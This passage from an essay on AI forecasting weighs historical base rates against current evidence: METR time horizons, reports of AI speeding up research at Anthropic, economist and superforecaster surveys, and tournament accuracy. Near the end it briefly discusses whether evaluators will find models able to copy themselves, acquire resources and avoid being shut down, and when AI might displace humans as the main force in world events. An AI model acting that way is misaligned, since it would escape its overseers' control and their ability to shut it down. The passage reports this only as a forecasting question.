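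Comparing this century with all others requires the strongest evidence about the present. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues for starting with a very low probability that ours is the most influential time, because so many other times could be. In Karnofsky's version of the argument, humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, this century's chance of being the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

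Karnofsky himself gave a probability of 15% to 30% that this is the most important century. Reaching even 15% would take evidence with these likelihood ratios:

| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 15% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 176 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 17,600 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 1.8 million |

Karnofsky's main reply is that this century is not a random one. In the terms used earlier, the argument treats centuries as exchangeable, although we already know a lot that sets ours apart. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people built the first programmable computers less than a century ago. If humanity has billions of years ahead, we are also among the earliest people who will ever live, which makes it more plausible that our choices are unusually important. Karnofsky thinks these points justify a starting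 probability of about 1 in 1,000, which he admits is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate.

He also gives a two-thirds chance that by 2100 AI will be able to do essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology. This narrower claim is much easier to support, because he could start from Davidson's estimates, which put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 20%. Moving from 20% to two-thirds takes a likelihood ratio of only 8.

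The two starting points are hard to reconcile. Karnofsky gave at least even odds to each of two further steps from such AI to the most important century: that humans stop being the main force in world events, and that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying Davidson's 20% by two even chances gives 5%, fifty times the probability based on counting centuries. Someone who trusts the count of centuries could take it as a reason to doubt those even odds. This is the reference class problem again, because the claim belongs to two classes, claims about centuries and claims about research projects.

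MacAskill's argument is a good reason to be careful about accepting a momentous conclusion, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence. Everyday evidence often convinces people of things that started out much less likely. The chance that a particular ticket wins a lottery may be 1 in 10 million, but a newspaper report of the winning number is enough to convince most people, because newspapers very rarely print the wrong one. The evidence about AI is far less reliable than such a report.

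### People who said this time was different

Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, suggested applying base rates even to events without precedent, by collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had made up this class with the answer already in mind, and could just as well have chosen predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied that people's inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually an improvement.

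Nobody seems to have fully counted how often people were right to claim that past patterns no longer applied, but parts of the record look discouraging. For their 2009 book *This Time Is Different*, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff studied eight centuries of financial crises in 66 countries. They found that before many crises, investors and officials had argued that the old rules about debt no longer applied. Hanson, quoted in Yudkowsky's post *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, gave the dot-com boom as another example and recommended keeping "a wary open mind".

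Reinhart and Rogoff give strong evidence that confident explanations of why the old rules no longer apply are common before disasters, so such an explanation should not reassure anyone by itself. But because they started from crises, we can't tell from their cases how often claims of novelty turn out to be right. People who said around 1800 that steam and machinery would change the world, for example, were right that their time was different.

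AI's record of failed optimism is shorter than many people assume. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy review that found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate how strong it was. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as realistic in the medium term. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. This leaves perhaps one clear case in which experts expected human-level AI soon and were wrong. Laplace's rule would then give the next wave of optimism a one-in-three chance of being right. One case is too little evidence to rely on either that estimate or the claim that AI researchers have always been wrong.

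People on the other side have a favourite list too, of experts who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, checked four examples used by the philosopher Toby Ord, by Yudkowsky or by both, and found all of them murkier than they sound:

- **Ernest Rutherford** called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, and the physicist Leo Szilard is said to have thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. But it was partly irritation with Rutherford's remark that set Szilard thinking, and historians disagree about the timing. Rutherford may even have been hiding what he saw as a possible weapon.
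- **Enrico Fermi** called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, four years before he was running a reactor, as Ord tells it. When someone asked what he meant, he said 10%. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.
- **Wilbur Wright** said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and flew two years later. The only evidence is a speech he gave in 1908, by which time the story made his achievement sound better.
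- **The atomic bomb** surprised most of the world in 1945. It was also a secret wartime project, whereas the leading AI companies sell their products to the public.

Readers disputed some of this. One argued that the Rutherford story supports Ord, because Rutherford's dismissal provoked the discovery, which shows how unpredictable technology is. Another pointed out that a listener who hears "remote possibility" will be misled even if the expert privately means 10%.

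Aird's more important objection is to how people found the cases. Anyone who searches the whole history of technology for bad forecasts will find four, whether experts are wrong 99% of the time or 1% of the time. Finding four therefore barely favors either view (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Four randomly chosen forecasts that all turned out to be wrong would be far stronger evidence. The list does refute the view that experts are never wrong, and Aird agrees with Ord that nobody should bet their life on an expert's dismissal. But neither the list of wrongly dismissed inventions nor the list of false novelties provides a base rate.

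### Evidence that points both ways

A forecaster has to estimate how probable each piece of evidence about AI itself would be under two hypotheses. The first is that AI is another general-purpose technology, and people will keep doing most of the inventing and most of the new tasks. The second is that AI breaks with the past and takes over both.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They had reached about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

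These are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI performs much worse when people judge the work as a whole. The estimates are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Results are weaker still on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

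Data from inside the companies show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents, AI systems that work through a task on their own, succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is rapid progress from 23% in March, but these tasks are still far shorter than 27 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that the length of real tasks AI can handle is growing much more slowly than the test results imply. Part of the recent pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to companies rapidly expanding one kind of training, and predicts that progress will slow once that training uses a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

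Rapid exponential improvement is consistent with a break from the historical pattern, but it is also common in ordinary general-purpose technologies. Computers improved exponentially for decades while people continued to do most of the work. The rapid growth in AI time horizons is therefore only modest evidence of a break.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that its newest public model had scored 41.3%. This is closer to the mechanism than a software test, because somebody once paid a person to do each project. But freelance projects come with a clear brief and a definite end, and they are existing tasks. Every general-purpose technology has taken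 over existing tasks, though the speed of this rise is unusual.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. He considers the signs of productivity gains debatable and not large. The construction boom doesn't help us choose between the hypotheses, because the railways had several such booms. The small productivity gains count only slightly against a break, because a break that hasn't happened yet wouldn't show up in the figures.

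Sales look more dramatic. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. This is surprising because growth normally slows as companies get bigger. The growth shows that customers find AI useful, which both hypotheses predict.

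Evidence from AI research itself is the most relevant to the self-improvement loop, and also the most confusing. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements can both be true, because if each advance is harder than the last, AI's help may be what keeps progress steady.

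METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reached a different conclusion about the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the test scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

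Outsiders can't check the 1.9 figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The figure is also far below what employees reported. Those using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Either they were overestimating, or something other than their own work was holding progress back.

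Even so, the result was hard to predict from past technologies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who takes such loops seriously, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Davidson deliberately ignored nearly everything about AI in his 2021 estimate. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he now regards the report as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating, more capable AI must supply much more research labour, the extra labour must be useful even without more computing power for experiments, and the resulting research must lead to still more capable AI. A twofold speed-up is good evidence that the first condition holds. It rules out the view that a shortage of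 computing power would have prevented any acceleration, but not the view that the shortage will stop it later.

### Putting the pieces together

Nobody has measured how probable any of this evidence is under either hypothesis. The figures below are invented, but they are roughly what a person might choose after reading it:

| Evidence | Probability if AI is another general-purpose technology | Probability if there is a break | Likelihood ratio |
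|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons double every few months | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Remote Labor Index rises from 2.5% to 41.3% | 30% | 60% | 2 |
| Little effect on productivity so far | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| AI research speeds up at Anthropic but not at Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

The four ratios multiply to 6. People did most of the inventing and most of the new tasks in all five of Perez's revolutions, so a forecaster who uses her list starts with a 1 in 7 chance of a break. Multiplying the odds by 6 raises that chance to 50%. A forecaster who uses the list of 24 starts at 1 in 26 and ends at 19%.

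Multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence because the pieces are not independent. The same few models produced the long time horizons, the freelance work and the faster research, and companies train those models on tasks that computers can check. Once a forecaster knows about the time horizons, the other two results are less surprising under either hypothesis. If the three together have a ratio of 3 instead of 9, the overall ratio is 2, and the forecasts become 25% and 7%.

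Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that news about models hardly bears on how AI will affect society, might set the first two ratios to 1. Even if they accepted the rest of the table, they would get 22% and 6%. A forecaster could also err in the other direction by leaving out the productivity figures, which are less exciting than the rest.

Evidence about the mechanisms would have a much larger likelihood ratio than anything in the table. For example, if AI were a technology like electricity, research at several AI companies would be very unlikely to keep accelerating for years while their staff and computing power stayed the same, and firms would be very unlikely to create many new kinds of work and give nearly all of it to AI. If firms instead spent a decade reorganising around AI and hired people for most of the new work, a forecaster could go back to relying mainly on the historical record.

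## How forecasters weigh history, and how their AI forecasts have turned out

Few forecasters write down likelihood ratios, but their published forecasts often show how much they rely on the past. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth. One, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, includes estimates taken directly from past revolutions. AI will add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it turns out like electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it turns out like computing in the United States around 2000.

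Goldman Sachs estimated a productivity boost of about 1.5 points based on the tasks AI can do, then noted that the electric motor and the personal computer had brought boosts of roughly the same size. It relied on history for the timing, assuming that productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, once around half of businesses have adopted the technology.

Most people combine history with other evidence less explicitly, so researchers have to ask them for their forecasts and their reasons.

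### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Philip Tetlock, of the Good Judgment Project, is a co-author. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of the economists and AI experts contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, but correcting for this made little difference to the results.

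Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030, then forecast American economic growth in each. These are the economists' answers, with growth averaged over the five years before each date:

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do in 2030 | Average probability | Median growth forecast, 2030 | Median growth forecast, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | 39% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
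| Moderate | Almost all the freelance software jobs that take five days | 47% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Overall forecast | – | – | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61%, but they expected the economy to grow at almost the same pace as in the previous five years, when growth averaged 2.4%. The 39% they gave to slow progress already looks high, because the best public models can now do tasks in METR's software tests that take people much longer than a day. Freelance jobs are messier than those tests, though.

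The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth still allows for some effect from AI. Most government and private forecasters expect about 2% in the late 2020s, and less by mid-century. The economists also expected growth in total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently the economy uses labour and capital, to rise from about 1% a year to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. Karger and colleagues point out that the computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points. The median economist therefore expects AI to have about half the effect of that boom by 2030, and a similar effect by 2050.

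Most of the economists don't expect even extremely capable AI to change growth very much. The low chance of rapid progress explains little of their caution. Weighting the three medians for 2030 by their probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the overall forecast. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and shrinking the other two probabilities in proportion, gives only 2.8%.

The forecasters are less sure about growth than their medians suggest. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% interval for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7% a year. The AI experts had a higher median of 5.3%, with an interval from 2.3% to 9.3%. Small differences in growth also add up. If growth rose to 3.5% instead of staying at 2.5%, the American economy would be about 25% larger in 2050.

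The economists' forecasts for work differ more from the historical record. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. They attributed roughly half of the fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI, and the rest to causes such as an ageing population. Yet they expected an unemployment rate of only 6%, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Someone who checked only that rate could conclude that work had recovered as usual.

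### The reasons they gave

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, describes the reasons economists gave for their forecasts. The most common was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Economists cited the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration or trade wars to offset some of the gains, or thought that shortages of energy and chips would limit them.

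Their forecasts of AI use show how long a delay they expected. They predicted that generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030 and 40% in 2050. Even in the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, they predicted only 24% for that year.

Several economists also doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth of 10% a year or more, because none ever has. This base rate is good evidence against such growth in the next few years, but weaker evidence about growth with AI that could replace most workers and researchers, because no economy has had such AI.

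Respondents whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth relied much more on the inside view. Some expected AI to make scientific breakthroughs before 2030 that would far outweigh population ageing and political trouble. Others thought the world might change so much that American GDP would stop being a useful measure. They asked whether GDP would include economic activity in space, or whether the United States would still exist.

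Karger and colleagues accept that their survey may have anchored forecasts too firmly to past trends, because the screen on which respondents entered their forecasts prominently displayed past data. A respondent who had spent an hour looking at a chart of growth between 2% and 4% might hesitate to enter 15%.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. Forecasters may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham thinks disagreement about AI's capabilities explains most of the difference between the forecasts.

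The low figure comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumes that AI can help with 20% of the tasks in the American economy, and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He estimates that AI will cut the labour cost of these tasks by 27%. Labour is only part of the total cost, so productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh instead consider a scenario in which AI can do every task within 20 years and growth rises to about 18% a year.

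These examples support Cunningham. If firms automated all the tasks that Acemoglu thinks AI can help with, rather than just 23% of them, his method would still predict a productivity gain of only about 3% over ten years. Most of the gap between his estimate and Korinek and Suh's must come from what they assume AI can do. But a model's results are not always its author's forecast. Epoch AI's GATE model produced the figure of 30 points, and its lead author, Ege Erdil, says he doesn't expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years.

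Karger and colleagues tested the same question on their survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They first combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one. They then imagined drawing a scenario at random, using the economists' probabilities, then an economist, and finally a growth rate from the range that this economist thought possible in that scenario. The growth rates drawn this way would vary for four reasons:

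| Why forecasts of growth to 2030 vary | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists disagree with one another about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree with one another about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Each economist's own uncertainty accounts for by far the largest part of the variance. Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4%, and nearly all of that disagreement is about what happens to the economy at a given level of AI. The pattern is the same for 2050, and for jobs and inequality.

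A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. In February 2026 the Institute asked another group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a shorter version of the questions. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey. The panel's economists still forecast growth of 2.5% to 2030, although their forecast for 2050 was somewhat higher, at 3%.

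However, the 0.3% doesn't show that the economists agreed about AI. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of less than 7%, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The figure is small because of how the calculation works. With two scenarios, the last row of the table comes from

(difference in average growth between the scenarios)² × variance of the economists' probabilities

On average, the economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so their disagreement about how likely each scenario was had little effect on their growth forecasts. If they had expected rapid progress to add ten points, and nothing else had changed, the same disagreement would have produced 100 times as much variance and mattered almost twice as much as their disagreement about the economics.

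An invented example from Karger and colleagues shows this reversal. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Their disagreement about the chance of rapid progress now contributes 11% of the variance, and their disagreement about its effects 3%.

Cunningham's conclusions and the survey's may therefore both be right about the forecasts each covered. People who think highly capable AI would make the economy grow several times faster disagree mainly about when it will arrive. Most economists in the survey don't think it would speed up growth that much, so news of faster AI progress does little to change their growth forecasts. The two groups disagree mostly about economics, and the survey includes few people from the first group.

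Two economists considering the rapid scenario may still disagree about AI, because one imagines AI that only just meets the description and the other imagines AI far beyond it. The calculation would count this as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because respondents described the scenarios in fairly similar ways.

### How forecasts from 2022 turned out

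Nobody can score these growth forecasts before 2030, but the Institute has scored some older forecasts of what AI would be able to do. They come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. According to an account Hadshar wrote with the Institute, the tournament had four stages over four months and rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts. It ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

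The tournament attracted most attention for its long-range forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. We won't know for a long time which group was closer, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

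| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
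| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. This was probably because they expected AI to keep improving at roughly its earlier pace, and it improved faster. The scores don't prove this, since forecasters could have arrived at low forecasts for other reasons.

How strongly this evidence counts against the superforecasters depends on how closely the four results are connected. If they were independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters and 1 in 500 according to the experts, a likelihood ratio of 65 in the experts' favour. But the same advances in language models helped with all four. If the four results effectively count as one, the ratio is only about 3. A forecaster who dismissed three past revolutions as too few would be inconsistent to treat four related test results as a long track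 record.

The Institute also singled out these four results as surprises. The 38 questions covered other signs of AI progress, so the table may make the forecasters look worse at predicting AI progress than they were.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million tonnes, and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. That is a reason to doubt that their better AI scores came from a general understanding of new technology.

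The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

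The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This counts in favour of base rates, which gave good answers to many of the questions scored so far. But they can still fail on questions where change speeds up, and a forecaster can't easily tell beforehand which questions those will be.

### What the scores leave open

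The tournament has provided little evidence about AI's economic effects. Someone could have predicted the Olympiad gold medal correctly without knowing whether AI will raise growth. The economists expected modest growth mainly because they expected slow adoption, which test scores don't measure. In 2030, the Institute can score the tournament's questions about workforce participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. Karger and colleagues' forecasts for 2030 will provide a more direct test.

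The Institute also learned almost nothing about who is right on the long-range questions from people's accuracy on the short-range ones. The correlations between that accuracy and people's estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had been much more or much less worried than the rest, others would have had some reason to follow them.

One of the questions for 2030 could still separate the groups. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. But this is another question about AI's capabilities, closely related to those already scored, and its answer depends on one person's opinion.

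### From credit cards to electricity

Forecasters have become more impressed by AI since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) describes a survey of the institute's panel in April and May. In one question, panelists rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by how much they change society. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is for a technology of the millennium, such as farming. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

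In the summer of 2025, superforecasters most often chose level 7 as the most likely outcome for AI. Nine months later, they most often chose level 8. Many of them had moved AI from the reference class of credit cards to that of electricity. The experts' forecasts changed less but had started higher. Since the historical record was the same, the superforecasters must have been responding to current developments or to other people's opinions of them.

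On average, the experts now give a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10, making it at least as important as farming. This is hard to reconcile with the panel's February forecast, in which the median expert gave only a 10% chance that the American economy would be growing by more than 6% a year around 2050. Both answers can be right if AI transforms society without greatly speeding up growth, or transforms it only after 2050. Some respondents may also have treated "a technology like farming" as a grand label, without working out what it would mean for the economy.

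The panel also forecast AGI, which the Institute defined as AI that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

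Davidson's calculation from the record of past research gave AGI a 20% chance by 2100. Moving from 20% to 80% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that these forecasters treat what they know about AI itself as strong evidence. They moved a long way from the historical estimate for AGI's arrival, while the economists forecasting AI's effects stayed close to the historical pace of growth.

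Even the updated forecasts soon looked low. Panel members predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert and superforecaster expected it to rise to about 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

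### Whether superforecasters should be trusted on AI

Superforecasters earned their name on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics, and their low estimates of the danger from AI have annoyed people who work on it. In an online discussion, one critic argued that nobody should change their mind about AI because of what superforecasters think. The critic said that they had a poor record of predicting AI test results and that their main arguments were base rates such as "new technologies rarely cause extinction". In the critic's view, a detailed argument about superintelligence makes such a base rate irrelevant, because AI is more like a smarter species than another invention.

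This base rate is also weak because nobody could observe a technology that had driven humanity extinct. People who check the record will always find that none has, even if some past technologies were very dangerous and humanity survived by luck.

Another participant replied that the critic's argument was partly circular, because it used the critic's own view of AI to reject people who disagreed with that view. The participant accepted that superforecasters' mistakes on AI tests should count against them, but asked how much, since someone who correctly predicted test scores may have no special insight into extinction. The critic answered that base rates do matter, and that the hard part is choosing the right one. The dispute had become another case of the reference class problem, over whether to compare AI with new inventions or with new species.

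The critic also suspected that superforecasters know little about AI. A former employee of Metaculus, a forecasting website, agreed, describing superforecasters who had barely heard the arguments that AI is dangerous and showed no interest in them. That may be true of many, but it can't be the whole explanation. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

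The sceptics and the worried group barely persuaded one another. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, and half of those who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started paying more attention to the danger.

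Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant field, and about what would follow. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

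The participants then looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the worried group would become less worried if it didn't. But on average they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.
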